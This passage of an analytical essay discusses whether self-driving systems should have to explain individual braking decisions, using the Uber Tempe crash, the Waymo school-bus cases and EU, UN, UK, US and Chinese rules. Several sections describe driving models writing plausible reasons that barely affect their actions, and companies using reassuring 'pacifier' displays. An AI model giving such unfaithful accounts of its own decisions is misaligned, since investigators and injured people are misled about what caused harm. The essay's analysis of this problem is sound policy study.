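The system detected her early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was walking across the road, and predicted her path from the new label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and that an object labeled "other" would stay where it was. Uber's design also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

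At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so and classified the situation as an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. Uber told investigators that it added this delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently when there was no hazard. The system did not alert the driver when the delay began.

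After that second, the system would brake up to its limit only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 63 km/h.

The log contains enough data for a rough but-for test. Under Uber's braking limits, a car travelling at 72 km/h needs about 42 metres to stop if the brakes respond at once. The car was about 50 metres away when the system first labelled the pedestrian a bicycle. If the system had kept her earlier positions, predicted that she would cross and braked then, the car could have stopped in time. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away, which was too close to stop.

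Volvo's cars have their own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever it was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated the crash with its braking switched on, using 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car avoided hitting her in 17, and braking cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic.

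The NTSB nevertheless gave the probable cause of the crash as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Explaining the software's decision therefore only partly explains the crash. It also doesn't settle who should pay, since the NTSB does not assign fault and US law bars its reports from evidence in civil claims for damages.

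### What an end-to-end system would have recorded

The NTSB's explanation drew on data showing how the system had classified the woman and where it expected her to go, and on rules from Uber that connected this data to the braking. An investigator would have struggled to make sense of "bicycle, staying still" without knowing that a new label erased the old positions. Even with the rules, the sequence of labels does not show what in the lidar data made the classification switch between "vehicle" and "other".

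An end-to-end system could record the same sensor data, speeds and braking commands, along with each planned trajectory. Some end-to-end planners, including SparseDrive, also produce a list of detected objects, so their logs could include "bicycle, 50 metres ahead". In other designs, the list is a side output, and the trajectory may not depend on it. A driving VLA could add a sentence about the cyclist, but an investigator could treat it only as a hypothesis to test.

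In an end-to-end system, the rule about discarding old positions would be much harder to find. If a trained network lost track of people whenever their appearance changed, no engineer would have written that down, and the investigator would have to discover it by replaying the recording in simulation with small changes, using the same version of the network. But engineers can put a hand-written safeguard like the one-second delay around any network and log when it operates. At Tempe, an end-to-end system could therefore have left a readable account of the last 1.2 seconds, but probably not of the 4.4 seconds before them, when the actual system had detected the woman but failed to predict that she would cross.

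### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

The NTSB is investigating why robotaxis from Waymo, which relies heavily on trained networks, have passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, while children were getting on or off. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the preliminary findings about one such case, on 12 January 2026. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its two stop arms. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

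"It drove on because the assistant said no" is probably true, since the car stopped, asked and set off after the reply. To confirm it, an investigator would have to replay the same moment with the answer "Yes" and see whether the car stayed stopped. But the reply can explain only why the car set off again, not why the system needed to ask about a bus with flashing lights in clear weather or why the assistant got it wrong. Investigators can at least question the assistant. The preliminary findings also do not show how much of the decision came from a trained network.

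The other cases may have had different causes. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen violations in Austin by January 2026, including at least four after a software update Waymo released in November to address the problem. The company said none of the events involved a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

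In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A recall query examines whether an earlier recall fixed the fault. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had fully deployed the corrected software.

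The update may still have helped despite that figure. If the reports began with the school year in August 2025, there were about three months of school before the update and nine after it, so 60% of the incidents would have come after the update even if it had halved the monthly rate. But if Waymo's engineers had found and removed the whole cause, there should have been almost none after it. NHTSA can tell from the count alone that they had not, but the engineers need explanations of individual incidents to know what to repair next.

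### Three proposals for a duty to explain

In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission on the ethics of driverless vehicles proposed a "duty to explain". The people and organisations behind a vehicle, rather than its software, would have to explain the vehicle's actions to those entitled to hold them responsible, such as a court. The group also wanted developers to make automated decisions easier for users to understand, using plain language. These tasks differ because a court may need a long technical explanation that would be useless to a passenger.

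A focus group at the International Telecommunication Union made a more specific list for its Molly problem, about the girl hit by an empty self-driving car. The things it said the public might expect the system to be able to recall included when it detected Molly, whether it detected her as a human, when it recognised the risk of a collision and what it did about it. The group also asked whether people would expect the same after a near miss.

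The Tempe data are enough to answer all of those questions, but the answers leave out that the system lost the woman's earlier positions, which is the fault an engineer would have to fix. For an end-to-end system, "When did it detect Molly?" may have no answer, because the network may contain nothing that represents a detected person. A developer could add an output that reports people, but its timestamp would not show when, or whether, Molly began to affect the trajectory.

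In its 2022 report on self-driving vehicles, the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, discussed explanation mainly in terms of accountability and learning from incidents. It wanted companies to keep enough data for investigators and regulators to work out afterwards why a vehicle had made an important decision. This is closer to the NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash than to a car that explains itself. The data would also let investigators run experiments on the recorded scene, which they would need to do to explain an end-to-end system's decisions.

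### What the law requires in December 2026

Legislators have mostly required other things. One is recorded data. Another is a safety case, which is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use. The main rules compare as follows:

| Rules | Reason for a single decision | Recorded data | Documentation or safety case | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
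| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No | Yes | Yes | In force |
| UN regulation on automated driving | No | Yes | Yes | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | Not for driving | Only through vehicle law | Only through vehicle law | In force |
| EU data protection law | Doubtful | Access to one's own personal data | Only about personal data | In force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | No general duty, but officials can ask | Details left to regulations | Details left to regulations | Full scheme planned for 2027 |
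| US federal rules | No | Crash reports | No approval before sale | In force |
| Chinese national standards | No | Yes | Yes, from July 2027 | Partly in force |

### European approval tests what the car does

In Europe, a national authority must generally approve a car model before the manufacturer can sell it, a process called type approval. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the procedure for fully automated vehicles, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March 2026. The manufacturer must document the system's design and how it deals with hazards. The authority audits the company's safety management and tests the vehicle. The manufacturer must then report on how the vehicles perform in use.

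The tests put the vehicle in defined traffic scenarios, such as a pedestrian crossing or another car cutting in. Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, devote a separate addendum to these tests and to the operational design domain. An older UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, shows how exact such a scenario can be. If a slower car cuts in, the system has to avoid a collision when the time to collision is longer than

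v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first part allows for braking at 6 m/s² and the second for a short delay. If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. (The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.)

A self-driving system passes a test if it avoids the other car, regardless of which feature of the scene it reacted to. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) analyses Regulation 2022/1426 as a response to several kinds of opacity. These include the opacity of the algorithm and of behaviour that nobody can fully inspect in a laboratory because it emerges only when a vehicle meets an open, changing environment. Eriksson finds that the regulation addresses this opacity by limiting where the vehicles may drive, testing the behaviour of the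 whole system instead of the mechanisms of its components, and monitoring the vehicles after they go on sale.

Scenario tests can still reveal a wrong reason if they separate the possible causes, for example by repeating a pedestrian test without the car in front. But they cannot cover every accidental cue, and Eriksson concludes that the approval process never resolves the remaining uncertainty. That process leaves regulators and companies to adjust the rules and the technology once the vehicles are in traffic, which in Eriksson's view makes the public the subjects of a continuing experiment.

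### The UN rules and their black box

The new UN regulation extends this approach to many more countries. Manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They do so in a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence, which the authority reviews. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, a co-chair explains that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that manufacturers must show that their simulations and track tests are credible.

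A safety case could include evidence about why a system brakes, such as replays of a scene with and without a pedestrian, or it could rest on how often the system brakes in time. Either way, it would not explain why the system made a particular stop after approval.

The regulation does not bind anyone yet. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had given an earlier expected date, about a month after the vote in June. The matching rules for the United States, Canada and China come under a separate agreement, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports.

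The UN rules also require a data storage system for automated driving. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, compares it to an aircraft's black box. It stores time-stamped flags that show, for instance, whether the automated system was in control and when it braked or signalled. TRL considers such data enough to reconstruct a system's behaviour before, during and after an event. But a flag for "emergency braking began" doesn't identify what triggered the braking.

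Regulation No. 157 requires the recorder to store a "reason" for certain events, where there is one, from a fixed list. If the system asks the driver to take over, for example, the recorder stores whether this was because of a planned event, an unplanned event or an unavailable driver. That entry would not tell an investigator whether the car braked because of a pedestrian or a brake light.

Camera images would help more, and GlobalAutoRegs also lists a draft annex that would require them from seven seconds before a triggering event until seven seconds after it. That would cover the whole Tempe sequence, but the woman became visible in Uber's camera recordings only about two seconds before impact. Radar and lidar had detected her more than three seconds before that. To rerun a network that uses those sensors, an investigator would also need their data and the exact software version.

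Some cars record much less. An ordinary event data recorder, which all new cars in the EU have had to carry since July 2024, stores values such as speed and braking around a crash but not what the car detected. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, complains in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* that reports of failures in assisted driving go to approval authorities and remain closed to independent researchers and the public. The Council argues for more openness and is not neutral, but the restriction it describes would limit who could check a manufacturer's explanation.

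### A right to explanation that stops short of the car

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, to make a decision that significantly affects them. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not cover driving. Article 2 exempts AI in products under the vehicle approval laws from nearly all of the Act's direct duties. Article 86 also excludes systems for critical infrastructure, a category that includes safety components in road traffic management. The Act requires the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Those requirements include technical documentation and automatic logs,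 so these may eventually apply to cars, but they do not include the right to an explanation.

Data protection law more plausibly covers a single event. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them is fully automated and affects them significantly. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a credit check that giving someone a complex formula would not satisfy this right. The person has to be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

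For Molly, that would mean telling her parents whether the car would have braked if she had been taller or worn a lighter coat. But a court would first have to accept that the car made a decision about her, as an identifiable person, from her personal data. That is doubtful for a network that turns camera images into a trajectory without identifying anyone. Her parents would have a stronger case for getting a copy of any recording in which she can be recognised, though it would not show why the car didn't brake.

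The EU's new Product Liability Directive may do more for claimants. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a claimant makes a plausible case for compensation, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can require it in a form that is easy to understand. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive doesn't oblige a carmaker to explain why its car failed to brake, but a carmaker that can't explain it may find it harder to rebut such a presumption.

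### Britain, the United States and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to drive safely and legally, with safety principles based on the standard of careful and competent human drivers. It lets officials demand information from the companies responsible for a vehicle, but it does not give crash victims a right to an explanation. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future harm, not to assign blame. The Act leaves much of the detail about evidence and data to later regulations, and the government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

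The Act also makes it an offence for those companies to withhold safety-relevant information from the authorities or to give them safety-relevant information that is false or misleading. A company that knowingly presented a post-hoc rationale as the cause of a crash could be prosecuted. If the company sincerely believed an explanation its own model had written, its liability would be less clear and would probably depend on what it had done to check the explanation.

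US federal law does not require vehicles to be approved before sale. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if it finds a defect. Companies need an exemption for vehicles that don't fit the standards, for example because they have no steering wheel. In 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on interim guidance for such exemptions. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), it also asked for comments on the UN text.

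Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA, which in 2026 sought to renew that duty with fewer requirements and more focus on safety-critical information. The reports describe what happened. If a company later files a recall, NHTSA asks for the cause of the defect, which is the closest thing to a demand for a reason. The answer covers a fault in a whole group of vehicles, so "the software sometimes failed to stay stopped for school buses" might describe the defect without explaining any individual incident in Austin.

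Federal law is weaker still for systems that assist a human driver. *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports on two crashes in which Ford cars using the company's BlueCruise system drove into stationary vehicles. Neither the drivers nor the system braked. The NTSB found that no federal rule requires such systems to record data during a crash, so manufacturers often cannot report these crashes properly. California goes further for autonomous vehicles that the public can use, requiring them to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. That is several times the length of the Tempe sequence, so an investigator who also had the software would have enough data to rerun it.

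China has had a mandatory standard for automated-driving data recorders since January 2026, initially for new vehicle types. China published a broader standard for the driving systems, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told the UN negotiators that the national rules would follow the UN draft and add more detailed provisions. Both cover how the system performs and what evidence the manufacturer holds, but not why the system made a particular decision.

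## Should a rationale be a condition of putting a system on the road?

Companies can put self-driving systems on the road in Europe, the United States and China without having to explain any individual braking decision. In 2018, a House of Lords committee proposed a much stricter rule. It said nobody should deploy an artificial intelligence system of any kind that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks. It also wanted regulators in some safety-critical fields, such as medicine, to be able to insist on more transparent systems even if they were less accurate, though a less accurate system in a car could hit more people.

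### Judging a system by its record

In a 2018 interview with *Wired*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued against requiring explanations. He said that regulators should judge systems by how they perform, and that demanding explanations leads to made-up ones. According to *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022), he considers explanations unnecessary because people cannot explain their own neural processes either.

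The experiments on driving vision-language-action models support Hinton's worry about invented explanations, since a model can write a sensible reason that has little effect on the path it chooses. His comparison with people is weaker. Someone who asks why a driver braked wants to know whether the driver would have braked without the pedestrian, not how the driver's neurons worked. Engineers can test the same thing for a network.

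Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, put the case in numbers in *Can we test robocars the way we tested regular cars?*, a blog post from June 2017. He imagines two systems that have been through the best tests anyone can devise, in simulation and on the road. The explainable one has a safety incident every 100,000 miles, and the unexplainable one has an incident every 150,000 miles. Over a billion miles, that gives

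1,000,000,000 / 100,000 = 10,000 incidents, and 1,000,000,000 / 150,000 ≈ 6,667 incidents.

A law that allowed only the explainable system would lead to about 3,333 more incidents per billion miles. Templeton thinks passing such a law would be insane.

*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) notes that doctors can be justified in prescribing a drug without knowing how it works, or why it harms some patients and not others. The same reasoning seems to justify relying on an AI system that is generally reliable. *Beyond Explainability* (2025) argues for validation instead of explanation, and cites the simulated and real-world tests of self-driving cars as an example. However, unlike a drug, whose ingredients stay the same after its trial, a car's network may have been retrained several times since it was tested.

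### How many miles the comparison needs

Templeton's example assumes that both incident rates are known. If each system were instead judged on a million test miles, the explainable one should have about 10 incidents and the other about 7, but chance has a large effect on such small counts. The explainable system would have fewer incidents in about one comparison in six.

After m million miles each, the expected difference is 3.33m incidents, and its standard deviation is about 4.08√m. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 standard deviations:

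3.33m = 2.8 × 4.08√m, so m ≈ 12.

That means 12 million miles for each system. Deaths are much rarer than incidents. If they were a thousand times rarer, the same comparison would take 12 billion miles for each system. After every retraining, someone would also have to decide how many of the earlier miles still counted.

The incidents may also differ in severity. Suppose 1% of the explainable system's incidents seriously injure someone, compared with 2% of the other's. Over a billion miles, there would be 100 serious injuries with the explainable system and 133 with the other, so the other would be more dangerous despite having fewer incidents.

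Templeton is unsure whether engineers could repair the explainable system faster. He writes that with the unexplainable one, they could make sure that a particular error did not recur, but not that they had eliminated similar errors. A small difference in the rate of repair can outweigh the gap he starts with.

Suppose each fleet drives 100 million miles a year, so that the explainable fleet has 1,000 incidents in the first year and the other has 667. If engineers cut the explainable system's incident rate by 30% a year and the other's by 10%, the explainable fleet has fewer incidents from the third year on (490 against 540). Its cumulative total is lower from the sixth year (2,941 against 3,124). If its rate falls by only 20% a year, its cumulative total stays higher until the eleventh year.

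These rates of improvement are made up, so a regulator cannot use them to choose a system. But they show that the answer can depend on how many years the regulator considers. Moreover, the extra people hurt in the early years would not be the ones who benefit later, and that benefit might never come.

### What a good record can hide

In the cyclist test of CW-Net, the car stopped every time, but only because a backup system overrode a planner that would have hit the cyclist. If the backup stopped the car in 99% of such encounters, a car whose planner ignores cyclists would fail to stop once in 100 encounters. A car whose planner misses only 1% of cyclists, independently of the backup, would fail once in 10,000. The second car would be a hundred times safer, but a short test would rarely reveal the difference, because the first car has a 90% chance of stopping in all of ten encounters and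 the second has a 99.9% chance.

Engineers understand how a car's body absorbs energy, so a good crash-test result at one speed is evidence about lower speeds. A count of successful stops is less informative because engineers have no comparable causal theory of a learned driving policy. Evidence about what makes the policy brake would supply part of such a theory.

Some faults may hardly appear in crash statistics. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* reports that by May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about "phantom braking", or braking for no apparent reason, in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. Counting complaints can reveal a problem, but engineers need to know what the software was reacting to in order to fix it.

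People who are hurt may also be owed an account of what happened. After the Tempe crash, the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez and the lawyer Mason Kortz argued in The Royal Gazette's *How do we hold AI accountable?* that overall statistics are sometimes not enough. They discussed a crash in Pittsburgh two months earlier, in which a truck ran a red light and hit a self-driving test car, sending two people to hospital. The software might have been partly at fault for not detecting the truck, or it might have made the best choice available. A low fleet-wide incident rate would not show which was true.

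*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* makes a moral argument for such accounts. Medicine involves relationships between people as well as cures, and people owe each other reasons they can follow and evaluate. An injured pedestrian has that kind of relationship with the company that put the network on the road, not with the network itself. A reader of Templeton's post added that an explanation can make a loss easier to bear, and that society might accept slightly more accidents in return for explanations. Templeton agreed that people want explanations for reasons other than safety, but objected to deliberately sacrificing safety for comfort.

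That sacrifice may not be necessary. The car does not have to produce explanations as it drives, because people can rerun the software after a crash and give a family an account weeks later. The company must store the right data beforehand, so this is partly a condition on the car's design.

### Must a readable system drive worse?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people need not choose between accuracy and understanding. In a statement published on US senator Chuck Schumer's website, she says it is often possible to build deep networks whose reasoning people can follow. Her example is a network that identifies birds in photographs, and she says the same approach could recognise objects for self-driving cars. She would require readable models by default in high-stakes decisions, except where a model is 100% accurate or people can easily check the result, neither of which applies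 to a car that has one second to brake.

In her 2019 article on black-box models, Cynthia Rudin argued that a separate explanation can never be completely faithful, because it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original. This is a good objection to a surrogate that claims to describe a whole network, but it does not apply to an explanation of one decision. For example, the statement "the car would have driven on if the pedestrian had not been there" can be entirely true of a network with billions of parameters.

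*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) accepts that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a system's workings, but argues that they can still improve users' practical understanding, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. An engineer could likewise use a rough explanation as a hypothesis to test. A passenger cannot test it, and a crash investigator should be wary of an explanation whose main use is to help a company justify itself.

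For driving, the evidence for Rudin's view is encouraging but limited. CW-Net and the rule-based planner in the nuPlan competition lost little or no performance in simulation, but both were given a ready-made list of objects. Recognising objects is also only part of driving, and a network that shows why it labelled something a pedestrian still has to decide whether to brake. A rule requiring a readable design would have little downside if that design drove as well as the best opaque one, but would be hard to defend if it had 50% more incidents, as in Templeton's example. A regulator would need to compare the driving performance of the available readable and opaque designs before deciding.

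### Do we ask less of human drivers?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that automated decisions are held to an unrealistically high standard because people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. They support a right to explanation, but think everyday reasons are usually enough. For example, "Mary stayed at home because she is saving for a house" explains Mary's decision without describing what happened in her brain. Bonezzi (2022) reports three experiments suggesting that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms.

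The reasons people give for their actions can be wrong. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, none mentioned its position. In later experiments by Johansson and colleagues, people chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenters then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. A driver who says "I braked for the pedestrian" may be inferring a likely cause in the same way.

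How often this happens is still in dispute. *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) says that people may observe some of their own reasoning and report it, or may work backwards from what they did to a story that fits. In Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*, Peter Norvig, then Google's research chief, suggested that machine learning might end up in a similar position, with one system trained to find an answer and another to generate an explanation for it.

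The philosopher Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that AI may be as transparent as people are but still thinks it should meet a higher standard. He argues that the standard should depend on how stable, uniform and safe the hidden processes are. Human processes evolved slowly and are much the same from person to person, while AI systems change quickly and differ in their training data and goals. Calling the human processes safe overstates the case, since drivers drink, fall asleep and look at their phones, but those failures are familiar and there are laws against them.

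Driving tests depend on the examiner's familiarity with how people make decisions. An examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and then lets that person drive for decades. If the learner stops for a pedestrian, the examiner can safely assume that the learner saw the pedestrian and did not want to hit anyone. A network that stops in the same place may have been reacting to brake lights.

One network also drives many cars. Suppose a human driver would mishandle a situation that comes up once in 10 million miles. At 10,000 miles a year, that driver would meet it about once in 1,000 years. A fleet that has the same fault and drives 100 million miles a year would meet it ten times a year.

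Engineers can replay a scene to a network with the pedestrian removed, which nobody could do with a person. People also have a claim to privacy that protects them from some kinds of inspection. It is therefore reasonable to ask for evidence about a network that no one could get from a human driver.

The reasons people give are also useful because they can shape what those people do next. When some of Johansson's participants chose between the same two faces again, they picked the one they had been tricked into defending. Some philosophers conclude that giving a reason is partly a commitment, which people then try to keep. A driver who tells a court "I always slow down at crossings" may take more care to slow down afterwards, but writing the same sentence does not make a driving VLA more careful.

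These replies support asking whether a stated reason predicts what the system will do. None of them justifies demanding a full account of a network's internal workings, which is what Zerilli and colleagues mainly oppose. Zerilli has since proposed a standard based on prediction, under which explanations of a system would have to predict its outputs at least as well as human reasons predict human decisions. "It braked for the pedestrian" would pass only if people who relied on it could predict the car's behaviour in new scenes that well.

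### What a duty to explain would reward

Suppose the law required a reason for every hard stop, and officials judged the reasons by reading them. One developer replays 100 stops and reports that its engineers could not find the cause of 20. Another trains a language model to caption the videos, and all 100 captions mention something visible on the road. The captions would look better to the officials, even though they cost less and provide no evidence about the driving network.

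Earlier experiments suggest this is a realistic danger. Human judges accepted slightly more of the BDD-X explanations from the unaligned generator than from the strongly aligned one, and Li Auto's best model chose better commands when it explained them afterwards. A developer under such a law could therefore improve both its system's driving and its approval rate by using explanations that did not influence the decisions.

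The law would also penalise some honest explanations. If a car braked for a shadow and its system reported this, a claimant could use the report as evidence of a defect. If there was also a pedestrian near the kerb, giving the pedestrian as the reason would be false but would cause less trouble. Penalties for false explanations would help only if somebody could detect the falsehood.

A company could meet a loosely worded duty to inform passengers with a screen that reassures them, whether or not what it shows affects the driving. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a "pacifier" screen in an Uber test car, which showed hazards in orange and red and safe zones in blue to calm anxious passengers.

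Courts might also unintentionally encourage companies to invent explanations. *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021) notes that courts and regulators are used to explanations told as a story about what options someone had and how they chose between them, and it questions whether AI systems can provide one. A company with a legal duty to describe the choice could still produce a description even if its network never compared any options.

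### Records, replays and tests

Other duties would be harder to meet with a good sentence:

| Duty | What would satisfy it | Main weakness | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a reason | A plausible sentence | The sentence may be false | Developers, slightly; anyone misled by a false reason |
| Keep records | Sensor data, planned trajectories and the software version | Records alone seldom show the cause | Developers; people whose images the car stores |
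| Allow replay | A working copy of the system that investigators can rerun on edited scenes | It covers only incidents that someone investigates | Developers and investigating agencies |
| Pass counterfactual tests | The right change in driving when testers add or remove one thing | Testers may miss the real cause | Developers and test authorities; the public, if a safer system arrives late |

The cost of storing records depends mostly on what triggers them. If a car's sensors produce a gigabyte of data a second, a record of the 30 seconds around a crash takes up 30 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. If the law also required a 30-second record every time a car braked firmly, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each did so 100 times a day would have to store 3 million gigabytes a day. Those records would also include images of many people not involved in any crash.

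Replay avoids some of the usual objections to requiring explanations. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) lists fears that such a requirement would stifle innovation, expose trade secrets or make systems less accurate. A replay cannot make the driving worse because it leaves the network unchanged. The investigator also does not have to see the network's weights, because the agency can choose the edits, such as removing the pedestrian or turning the light green, and watch the company run them on its own computers. The company would have to keep every released version in working order, with a simulator to run it in, and the agency would need staff who could tell whether the simulation was credible.

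Counterfactual tests before approval would be the only duty in the table that checks the causes of braking before anyone is hurt. They also weaken the contrast that *Beyond Explainability* draws between validation and explanation, because replaying a scene without the pedestrian tests both how the car performs and why it brakes. Computing time need not be a serious obstacle. Testing 20 possible causes in 300 scenes each, with and without the cause, takes 12,000 replays. If each replay takes 20 seconds at normal speed, the full set takes about 67 hours on one machine, or 40 minutes on 100.

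Realistic scenes would probably cost more than the computing. Templeton points out that once a scenario exposes a problem, every developer fixes it, and the scenario loses much of its value as a test. He also expects developers to pay more for new dangerous scenarios than government agencies will. A test authority would therefore need a steady supply of scenes that developers had not seen, and a budget large enough to pay for them. If the authority passed these fixed costs on as fees, large companies could absorb them most easily.

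A regulator could limit the expense by testing the most dangerous functions first. Fossa, Arrigoni and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalising the Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, propose that engineers apply the EU expert group's ethical recommendations one function at a time. They intend this to guide discussion among designers, but a regulator could use the same approach and, for example, require counterfactual tests for emergency braking before requiring them for parking.

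Testing also takes time, so Templeton's argument applies to it too. If a new version would prevent 50 injuries a month, a two-month wait for tests allows 100 injuries. That assumes the version is as good as its developer believes. If the tests show that it brakes for pedestrians only when the car ahead does, the wait may have prevented more injuries than it allowed.
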